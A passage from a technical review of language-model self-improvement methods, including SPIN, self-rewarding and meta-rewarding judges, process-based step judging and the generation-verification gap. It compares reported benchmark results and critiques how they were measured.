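For the logistic loss, they also work out where a round ends if training finds the exact minimum:

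$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Take a prompt with only two possible answers. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while in the reference data each appears half the time. With λ = 2, the first answer's probability becomes 0.8 × √(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.63 and the second's 0.2 × √(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.32. Scaling these to add to 1 gives 0.67 and 0.33. Other values of λ behave quite differently:

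| λ | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.71, 0.29) |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.59, 0.41) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 0.1 | (0.000004, 0.999996) | almost (1, 0) |

Each round in the table multiplies the gap between the model and the reference data by 1 − 1/λ, where the gap is the difference in the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The model therefore approaches the data only if λ is above 0.5. At 0.5 it alternates between two states forever, and below 0.5 the swings get wider.

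The experiments set this parameter, which the paper's appendix calls β, to 0.1 in the first three rounds and 5 in the last. Taken literally, the formula predicts wild overshooting at 0.1. This didn't happen, presumably because training stopped far short of the minimum. Each round made only two passes over the data, at a very low learning rate. So the theorem shows where SPIN would stop, but gives no reason to expect these runs to get there.

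### The original results

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, which is Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat200k, a collection of 200,000 dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from it. From the second round on, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, for 100,000 in total. Their main measure was the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six tests, which include GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

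| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | – |
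| SPIN, round 4, then the same DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain. Scores fell slightly on two of the other tests, one of general knowledge and one of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

With longer training in round 1, the score leveled off below what round 2 reached, so new rejected answers from the improved model helped more than extra passes over the old ones. SPIN overtook DPO in its second round without any preference labels, although by then it had been through two training runs. Adding DPO at the end still raised TruthfulQA by 5 points, so the model evidently learned something from the GPT-4-labeled data that it had not learned from the reference answers.

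The comparison with SFT is less secure. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the same starting model and dialogues, but ten tests instead of six. In that paper, two passes of SFT on all 200,000 examples raised the average from 38.56 to 42.01, beating SPIN's best score of 41.14 on 50,000 examples. SFT on only 50,000 examples reached 40.65, half a point behind SPIN. The two papers disagree most on GSM8K, where further SFT lowered the score by about a point in the original paper and raised it by 16 points in the later one. Whether further SFT on this dataset still helps seems to depend on the training setup.

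### Who wrote the reference answers

The reference answers come from UltraChat200k, which is drawn from UltraChat, a set of about 1.4 million dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human-annotated, although they mention in their own paper how UltraChat was generated. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which presents UltraChat, starts from the view that language models are often better annotators than people.

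The chosen answer in every pair was therefore text from a more capable model. The Zephyr model had already trained on this text, so SPIN's gain comes from getting more out of the same data. Still, these experiments show a small model moving closer to a stronger one, which is a weaker result than a model improving on its own.

In an example from the paper, the starting model was asked how most commuters in Southampton travel and gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The reference answer began by noting that it had no access to current data, and after one round of SPIN the model's answer did too. On a similar question about the economy of Horsham, the round 3 model opened with the same disclaimer but then quoted growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report. The reference answer quoted no such forecasts, so the model had learned to copy the disclaimer but not to leave out figures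 it couldn't support.

SPIN trains the model to match p_data, the distribution of reference answers, so the quality of those answers also limits the model's performance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering with an answer key avoids this limit because it keeps any correct solution, including one better than anything in the dataset.

### When the model's answer is the better one

The ceiling can matter before the model has caught up with the data, because a model that is worse than the references overall can still beat many of them individually. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the reference answers and the answers of SPIN-trained Zephyr models from 0 to 100. In every round, about 30% of the model's answers scored at least as high as the reference.

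Some of the references are plainly bad. One just repeats the user's request to paraphrase a sentence. Others are a matter of taste. When a prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing, the reference is a refusal explaining that the assistant can't buy or review clothes, while the model describes a blouse it never owned. A judge scoring for helpfulness will prefer the model's answer, but a judge scoring for honesty may not. The 30% also includes ties, so the share of pairs with reversed labels is somewhat lower.

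These pairs are errors if the aim is better answers, but not by SPIN's own standard, because SPIN aims to imitate the references, good or bad.

Spreadsheet formulas are a second case, where quality is less a matter of taste. In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to turn questions about a table into formulas. To build a DPO baseline, Xie compared the model's formulas with the references by running both and, when the results matched, asking GPT-4.1 which was better. The model's formula won in 28.8% of the resulting pairs. Xie also inspected 500 references by hand and judged that 18.3% could be shorter or more idiomatic.

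### Why later runs were less steady

In the original paper, every round improved the average. Later papers that ran SPIN as a baseline found that it peaked and then fell back:

| Source | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, six tests | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, six tests | 58.7 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 | about 58.6 | – |
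| Wang, Sun and colleagues, ten tests | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Xie, formulas that match the reference | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | – |

The first three rows start from nearly the same Zephyr model, but the scores are comparable only within a row. Yang and colleagues trained on 20,000 prompts instead of 50,000, which may partly explain their small gains.

The proposed explanations contradict each other. Wang, Sun and colleagues think the gap between the two answers in a pair becomes too small. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two terms of the loss cancel, and the loss is the same for every model. But long answers to open-ended prompts are rarely identical. If the answers differ and only their distributions match, the original proof applies, and the loss keeps the model where it is.

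Yang and colleagues think training stagnates because the gap in probability between the model's answers and the references is too large. They found that after the first round, the model's answers hardly changed between rounds and stayed far less or more probable than the references. They argue that such a wide gap leaves the loss small and the gradient weak. But the loss uses the ratio of each answer's probability to its probability under the model at the start of the round, so every ratio begins at 1, however far apart the raw probabilities are. Their measurements are evidence against the idea that the gap had vanished, but they don't explain the stagnation.

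Mislabeled pairs are a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem. As the model improves, more of its rejected answers are good, and training pushes the model away from them.

### Mixing opponents and adding a third answer

One group of repairs keeps SPIN free of any judge. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the official SPIN code draws rejected answers from the last two models, while the published algorithm uses only the latest. They tested whether this matters on gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters, keeping the number of pairs the same. Their version also pulls the reference model slightly back towards the starting model:

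$$p_{\text{ref}} \propto p_t^{\,\alpha}\; p_{\text{start}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

They set α to 0.95 because the model barely changed with values below 0.8. With two past models supplying the rejected answers, the leaderboard average rose from 46.65 after the first round to 47.60 after the third. With only the latest model, the average rose from 46.63 to 46.69. These differences are small, and the two versions' GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points even in the first round, where the versions are the same by design. By the third round the GSM8K difference was 3.1 points, so some of the effect is probably real.

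T-SPIN, the method of Wang, Sun and colleagues, makes two changes. It adds a third answer, y₀, written by the starting model, and it drops the reference model:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\Big) + \beta\,\ell\Big(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y_0\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The second term trains the model to prefer its recent answers to its original ones, so the model can still learn even if the first term no longer provides a training signal. This term also labels answers by their origin, without checking that the recent ones are better.

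To address a different problem, T-SPIN drops the reference model and compares the two answers' probabilities directly. Suppose a round of SPIN raises the reference answer's probability from one in a million to two in a million and lowers the probability of the model's own answer from 1,000 in a million to 900. SPIN's loss falls, but the model is still 450 times as likely to write its own answer. In SPIN's second round, the reference answer had a higher reward but a lower probability than the model's own answer in nearly half of the examples.

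| Average over ten tests | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

By the last round, dropping the reference model added about 1.2 points and using the third answer added another 1.7. Most of T-SPIN's gain over the starting model comes from two tests, GSM8K and IFEval, the latter of which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions. The starting model scored just 2.8% on IFEval, so some of the improvement may come simply from learning the prompt format.

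*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, scores the two answers separately instead of training on the gap between them. With equal numbers of reference and model answers, the loss is −log σ(r) for a reference answer and −log σ(−r) for the model's own, where r is the log-ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. The first term always raises the reference answer's probability, and the second always lowers that of the model's answer. If the two answers are identical, the terms balance at r = 0, which keeps the model in place, whereas SPIN's loss would let it drift. The paper reports steadier progress than with SPIN, which again peaked at the third round.

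### Checking the rejected answers

The other repairs evaluate the answers before using them. In DNPO, by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. DNPO also adds noise to the reference model's predictions for the rejected answer. A small added layer learns how much noise to use to narrow the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, while the language model learns to widen it.

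DNPO raised the Zephyr model's average from 58.7 to 61.2 over four rounds, the first of which was ordinary SPIN. Relabeling helped most in the third round, when the model's answers beat the references most often. GPT-4o-mini also preferred DNPO's final answers to SPIN's by 57.5% to 28.1%, but this is weak evidence because the same model had chosen the training labels. Relabeling also removes SPIN's main attraction, which is that it needs no outside judge.

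FormulaSPIN, Xie's method, replaces the judge with a program that runs the formulas. Plain SPIN has an obvious flaw here. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, and if each is the reference for a different question, training pushes both up in one place and down in another. About 15–20% of the model's formulas in each round were correct alternatives of this kind. FormulaSPIN sorts the model's formulas by what happens when they run:

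- **Identical to the reference, or fails to run.** The pair gets a weight of 0.
- **Runs but gives a different result.** The pair gets a weight of 1.
- **Gives the same result in a different form.** The pair gets a small weight, equal to 0.25 times the share of such formulas among those not discarded. If they make up 40%, the weight is 0.1.

STaR uses its check to select which answers the model is trained to imitate, while FormulaSPIN always trains the model to imitate the reference and uses the check to select which answers to train against.

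| Training | Matches the reference exactly | Gives the right result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Plain SPIN, round 4 | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| DPO with GPT-4.1 labels | 72.2% | 84.5% |
| FormulaSPIN, correct alternatives discarded | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| FormulaSPIN, small weight on correct alternatives | 74.9% | 87.1% |

The reference formulas come from converted database queries, so SPIN can improve a model without using a chatbot's text as the target. However, plain SPIN raised correct results by only 1.3 points. Discarding correct alternatives to the reference formulas, along with formulas that fail to run, added another 4.5 points. Giving the correct alternatives a small weight then made almost no difference to correctness, but it raised exact matches by nearly 5 points, mostly by teaching the model to write formulas in the dataset's style.

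## Self-rewarding: the model scores its own answers

FormulaSPIN needs a program that can run the answers, and SPIN needs good answers supplied in advance. Requests for a cover letter or travel advice usually come with neither. Self-rewarding handles these requests by having the model grade its own answers. In principle, it also avoids SPIN's ceiling. But the model's ability to judge limits how well the method works, so it matters where that ability comes from.

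### Teaching one model to answer and to judge

Yuan and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 2 70B and trained it on two kinds of seed data. Both came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to a prompt and ranked them.

The first kind of data was 3,200 prompts, each with its top-ranked answer. The second was 1,630 examples of judging, each with a prompt, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. Open Assistant has human rankings but no justifications or scores, so a model trained only on the first kind of data wrote the judgments. Yuan and colleagues then applied rejection sampling to these judgments rather than to answers, keeping only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also threw out some of the 4s, because the model gave that score so often.

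SFT on both kinds of data produced the first self-rewarding model. Training on the judging data had little effect on the quality of its answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, they won 30.5% of comparisons against those of a model trained without the judging data, lost 30.9%, and tied in the rest.

### One round

Before the rounds began, a separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote a pool of new prompts by imitating eight examples at a time. Each round then goes as follows:

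1. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
2. The same model scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the program drops the prompt.
4. DPO on these pairs, starting from the current model, produces the next one.

Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

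The scoring prompt tells the model to add up points, one for each of these:

- The answer is relevant.
- It covers a substantial part of the question.
- It deals with the basics in a useful way.
- It reads as an AI assistant's answer, and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
- It is expertly tailored to the user, with nothing superfluous.

None of the five criteria is explicitly about whether the answer is correct. A judge may well decide that a wrong answer isn't useful, but a long, neat and mistaken solution like answer B in the pencil example could still score well.

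The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the model agreed with human rankings. An older prompt also used a five-point scale, but it described five grades and asked the model to pick one. The model trained without judging data agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs under that prompt and 65.1% under the additive one.

### What two rounds changed

The doubling of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, from 9.94% to 20.44%, happened over these two rounds. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the round 1 model to its predecessor 55.5% to 11.7%, and the round 2 model to the round 1 model 47.7% to 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found the same order. (SFT on answers that scored a perfect 5, with no rejected answers, brought no improvement.)

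Scores improved less in mathematics, code and reasoning, where the MT-Bench average rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, than in the other categories, where it rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the prompts contained little reasoning. They also suspect that the method mostly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

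The answers also more than doubled in length (usually counted in characters on AlpacaEval). Two later experiments with smaller models help separate length from quality. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a rule against long answers.

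The rule treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good. Suppose the scores for a prompt run from 3.0 to 4.5 and the tolerance is 40% of that range. The chosen answer is then the shortest one scoring at least 3.9, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.6.

| AlpacaEval 2 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% | – |
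| Same, length-controlled | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – |
| Same, answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 | – |
| Wu and colleagues: win rate | 25.1% | 27.1% | 29.8% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Same, length-controlled | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Same, answer length | 1,943 | 1,983 | 1,940 | 1,967 | 2,005 |

In the first experiment, the raw win rate rose by 12 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only half a point, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from longer answers. In the second, answers stayed the same length and the model still gained 10 points. Self-rewarding can evidently improve answers, but a rising raw win rate is poor evidence of improvement.

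The difference can't be attributed entirely to the length rule, since the two experiments also used different models and prompts. When Wu and colleagues switched the rule off for the fourth round alone, the length-controlled win rate was only 0.8 points lower.

### Where the judge's accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge separately, on human-ranked answers that they had kept out of training:

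| Model | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking | Kendall rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed answers only | 65.1% | 0.233 |
| Seed answers and judging data | 78.7% | 0.253 |
| After round 1 | 80.4% | 0.315 |
| After round 2 | 81.7% | 0.324 |

The paper's most striking claim is that the judge improved without any further judging data, and two rounds of self-rewarding did raise its agreement on pairs by 3.0 points. The other 13.6 points of the 16.6-point total gain came from the seed judging data, which had been filtered using human rankings. The test set probably contains only about 500 pairs, so steps of 1 or 2 points are not far above noise.

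Most of the gain in rank correlation, by contrast, came from the rounds. The two measures are hard to reconcile. With no tied scores, 78.7% agreement would correspond to a Kendall correlation of roughly 0.57 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), but the actual figure is less than half that. The two measures probably treat ties differently. It seems safe to conclude that human-ranked data accounted for most of the gain on the headline measure and that the rounds contributed something.

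Yuan and colleagues also ran the whole procedure without the judging data. The model often failed to follow the scoring format, and when it did, its scores tended to be 4. That left only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second. Answers still improved over the SFT baseline, though far less than in the main experiment. It's unclear how much of this difference came from worse judgments, because this run also had 7 times fewer pairs than the main experiment in one round and 16 times fewer in the other.

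### What else came from outside

Besides human rankings, the method had outside help from Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts. Meta had trained that model on more than a million human annotations. Yuan and colleagues used it mainly for convenience. When they asked their own models for new prompts, they got usable ones in all 30 trials, although the later models tended to go on to answer the prompts too.

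Claude 2's comparisons determined when DPO training stopped. It compared the model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from 200 steps earlier, using AlpacaEval's own evaluation prompt, so checkpoint selection closely resembled the final benchmark. The model produced its own training labels, but the full system relied on an outside judge to pick checkpoints, which made it less self-sufficient than the name "self-rewarding" implies.

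### Five-point scores from small models

If the judge gives two answers the same score, the pair can't be used for training. Averaging three scores makes ties less common because averages can differ by a third of a point, but small models still give tied scores so often that the method can fail.

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, tested how well models score answers on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With the five-point prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the better answer higher in only 17.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 49.8%. Guessing would get 50%. The models often gave both answers the same score, which counts as a failure, rather than systematically scoring the worse answer higher.

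The alternative in *IPO* asks a yes-or-no question about a single answer, such as whether the code is correct and does what the user wanted. A program then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

This score can take any value between 0 and 1, so ties almost disappear. Accuracy rose to 78.1% for the Mistral model and 77.7% for the Qwen model. Part of the gain comes from the questions, which differ for chat, code, mathematics and safety. When Garg and colleagues used questions from the wrong category, the Qwen model's accuracy dropped to 58.4%.

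Better labels led to better training. After one round of DPO on 4,000 prompts, Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4 with yes-or-no scores but fell to 48.0 with five-point scores. Most of that drop came from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

### Training the judge as well

Nothing in Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the judge directly. It improves, if at all, as a side effect of training on answers. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was why the gains ran out, and added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares its own judgments. A round goes like this:

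1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times.
2. The average scores, with the length rule, give pairs of answers.
3. For each prompt, a program finds the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
4. The program turns the wins into Elo ratings and pairs the best judgment with the worst. It drops pairs in which the chosen judgment is too long.
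5. DPO trains the model on both the answer pairs and the judgment pairs.

The first two rounds trained both answering and judging, and the last two trained only answering. Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after SFT on Yuan and colleagues' judging data, so human rankings play a part here too. In the table, judge agreement is how often GPT-4 agreed with the judge about the best and worst of seven answers, with ties counting as half.

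| | Self-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Meta-rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Self-rewarding: judge agreement | Meta-rewarding: judge agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

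Under plain self-rewarding, the judge got worse for two rounds and then recovered. Training the judge, as meta-rewarding does, prevented the dip, but by round 4 the two judges were level. Meta-rewarding's lead in win rate grew from 0.6 points after round 3 to 4 points after round 4, even though neither method trained the judge in round 4. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and plain self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Meta-rewarding probably helps, but these results don't show clearly that a better judge is the reason.

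The judge was also not very good in absolute terms. On 170 pairs where GPT-4 had a firm preference, the judge agreed with GPT-4 at most 58.6% of the time. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first and then slipped. The answers improved anyway, perhaps because the best and worst of seven answers are easier to tell apart than two random ones.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. After one round of training, it preferred the judgment with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for the one listed first rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these preferences made the judge score answers higher, raising its average from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. Scores so close to the maximum leave little difference between chosen and rejected answers.

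Each added layer of self-judgment is another place where bias can build up. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared biases among the unsolved problems of meta-judging. It also describes work that ranks judgments by whether they match a known correct verdict, which brings back an outside check.

### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Self-rewarding was weakest in mathematics, and one likely reason is that a long solution is hard to score accurately with a single number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*. GPT-4o's scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation 32% of the time, while its choices between two candidate next steps agreed 88% of the time. The second task involved steps instead of whole solutions and comparing instead of scoring, so either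 change could explain the difference.

The method builds a solution step by step. For each step, the model writes six candidates and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step, and the solution continues from the chosen step. If all six have the same number of wins, the program goes back a step. DPO then trains the model on the pairs of chosen and rejected steps.

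Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on seed data with SFT, then applied this method for three rounds. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7%, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.9% to 60.6%. Ordinary self-rewarding, with somewhat different seed data, raised the smaller model's average from 51.9% to 53.1% but lowered the larger model's from 57.1% to 55.8%.

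The averages overstate the method's gains because they weight small and large benchmarks equally. About four fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's gain comes from solving eight more problems across two competition sets, AIME 2024 (30 problems) and AMC 2023 (40 problems). Its accuracy on the far larger MATH benchmark rose by 1 point. The 7-billion-parameter model's 3.8-point gain on MATH is stronger evidence for the method.

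The judge's accuracy follows the same pattern as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, only more sharply:

| Accuracy at choosing the better step | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with three examples in the prompt | 57.2% | 73.4% |
| After SFT on seed data | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| After three rounds | 92.2% | 95.6% |

All of the improvement came from the seed data, which came from stronger supervision. OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgments, and Zhang and colleagues kept those that matched a separate reward model trained on PRM800k, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps. The test pairs come from the same process, which also discarded any pair on which o1's judgment changed when the order was swapped. The test therefore leaves out the more doubtful cases, and accuracy above 90% on it is little evidence of accuracy on those cases.

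Length bias may have moved from answers to steps. Over the three rounds, the larger model's solutions on MATH went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step length grew from 61 to 97, so total length hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues interpret this partly as progress towards better individual steps and partly as a reflection of the judge's preferences.

### When a model's two verdicts disagree

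A model trained with DPO provides two ways to rank any pair of answers. One is to prompt it to judge them. The other is to compare, as the DPO loss does, how much each answer's probability has risen relative to the reference model, and prefer the one that rose more. If self-rewarding works as intended, the two rankings should mostly agree.

Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's prompted judge and its implicit reward disagreed on about half of all pairs in every round, even on pairs from the round just completed. DPO had just trained the model on the labels for those pairs, so the implicit reward should largely match them. The prompted judge therefore disagreed with the previous judge about half the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer judge may be better, but two judges choosing at random would also disagree half the time. On RewardBench, excluding ties, the prompted judge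 was right only about 50% of the time.

Their remedy has two parts. An extra loss pulls the two verdicts towards each other, and DPO uses only the pairs on which they agree. The case for the second part is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If one verdict is right with probability a, the other with probability b, and their errors are independent, the accuracy on pairs where they agree is:

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

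Two judges that are each right 65% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 55% of pairs and be right on 78% of the pairs they agree on. If one judge is guessing, agreement adds nothing to the other's accuracy. Agreement also adds less when both make the same mistakes, such as favoring long answers, and pushing the judges toward the same verdict makes shared mistakes more likely. Zhou and colleagues partly guard against this with a length penalty and by averaging over four versions of the judging prompt.

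| Length-controlled win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B, implicit verdict | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Mistral-7B, full method | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, full method | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% |

For the weaker model, the implicit verdict alone worked better than the written one. The full method did much better than either, but consistency accounts for only part of that improvement. Removing the extra loss from the third round reduced that round's gain of 6.4 points by 2.2, and removing the selection of pairs reduced it by 2.5. The full method also relabels pairs throughout training, while the baselines label them once.

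### A judge that keeps up with the model

A fixed judge could eventually hold a model back, once the model's answers differ in ways the judge can't detect. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *J-Zero* by running the same loop with a fixed judge and with one that trains along with the model. Their judge is a separate, ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters, so this is not strictly self-judging, but it bears on Wu and colleagues' question of whether the judge has to improve too.

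The loop has two other parts, which begin as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base. A challenger writes tasks and earns a reward when the solver scores badly on them. The solver learns to score well, using GRPO. After each round the judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs, neither of which relies on its own scores:

- **Solver over challenger.** Both answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better because only the solver has practiced answering.
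- **Divided over direct.** The challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines them. The result counts as better than the solver's direct answer.

Like SPIN, this method labels answers by their origin. Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the labels. Its judgments matched 88% of the first kind of label in round 1, falling to about 66% as the tasks got harder. They matched only 21% of the second kind in round 1, so most of those labels were backwards. The match rate for the second kind was above 50% from round 4 and later reached 70–80%.

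| | 11 benchmarks with checkable answers | 3 open-ended benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| Adapting judge, without divided answers | 53.2 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| Adapting judge, both kinds of pair | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

The two versions performed similarly for three rounds. Then the solver trained with the fixed judge leveled off, while the other solver kept improving through round 10. Training with the fixed judge still produced about 70% of the total gain. Chu and colleagues used the benchmark averages to decide when to stop each run, so all the trained models' scores are somewhat inflated.

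The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Almost all of the gain came from pairs in which the better answer is the plainer one, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. By contrast, the biases of Wu and colleagues' meta-judge grew when it trained on its own verdicts.

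## When a model's own verdict can improve its answers

The adapting judge in *J-Zero* learned from labels that didn't depend on its own scores. A model that relies only on its own judgments has no such labels. Processing data can't add information to it, according to the data-processing inequality from information theory. A model that writes answers, grades them and trains on the grades is only processing what it already contains, so it isn't obvious how its answers can get better.

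The clues in a Sudoku puzzle determine its solution, so strictly speaking, anyone who has the clues already has all the information in the solution. Finding the solution still takes work, but checking a completed grid takes much less. Similarly, a model may be able to recognize a good answer even if it rarely writes one.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity that researchers can measure without training anything. Let f(y|x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and let w(x,y) be a weight based on the model's own verdict, such as 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Reweighting gives a new distribution:

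$$f_w(y\mid x) \propto f(y\mid x)\, w(x,y)$$

The generation-verification gap is J(f_w) − J(f), where J is the average quality of the answers. For mathematics, that is the solve rate.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its judge accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 right and 24 wrong. The accepted answers are then 57% right, so the gap is 17 points. If the judge accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the accepted ones would still be 40% right and the gap would be zero, however strict the judge was. In general, with a share p of right answers and acceptance rates a for right and b for wrong ones:

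$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The factor p(1−p) is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, so the judge needs a mix of right and wrong answers to each question, because the definition compares answers to the same prompt. If the model always solved 40% of the questions and never solved the rest, the same judge would still accept a set of answers that is 57% right, but only by rejecting more of the answers to the hard questions. No question would get better answers, and the gap would be zero.

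The model must then learn to reproduce the selected answers. If copying loses ε points of accuracy, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε. It can also improve by more than the gap, for reasons unrelated to judging. Two of Song and colleagues' models did so in the first round because SFT taught them to write the final answer in the required format. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that gain would have looked like a result of judging.

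### Where the gap appears and where it vanishes

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of base models (models without post-training), usually with 128 answers per question and one verdict per answer. Their quickest kind of verdict scored each answer by the probability of the word "Correct" relative to "Incorrect". For other kinds, the model wrote a short justification before giving a score or a yes-or-no verdict, or it compared answers in a knockout tournament.

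The table shows their results for Qwen-2 on school mathematics (GSM8K, with written scores), trivia (Natural Questions, with the quick verdict) and 4-by-4 Sudoku (with written reasoning). Gaps are in percentage points. The relative gap is the gain on each question divided by the room for improvement.

| Qwen-2 model size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: accuracy | 26.2% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 81.7% |
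| GSM8K: gap | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
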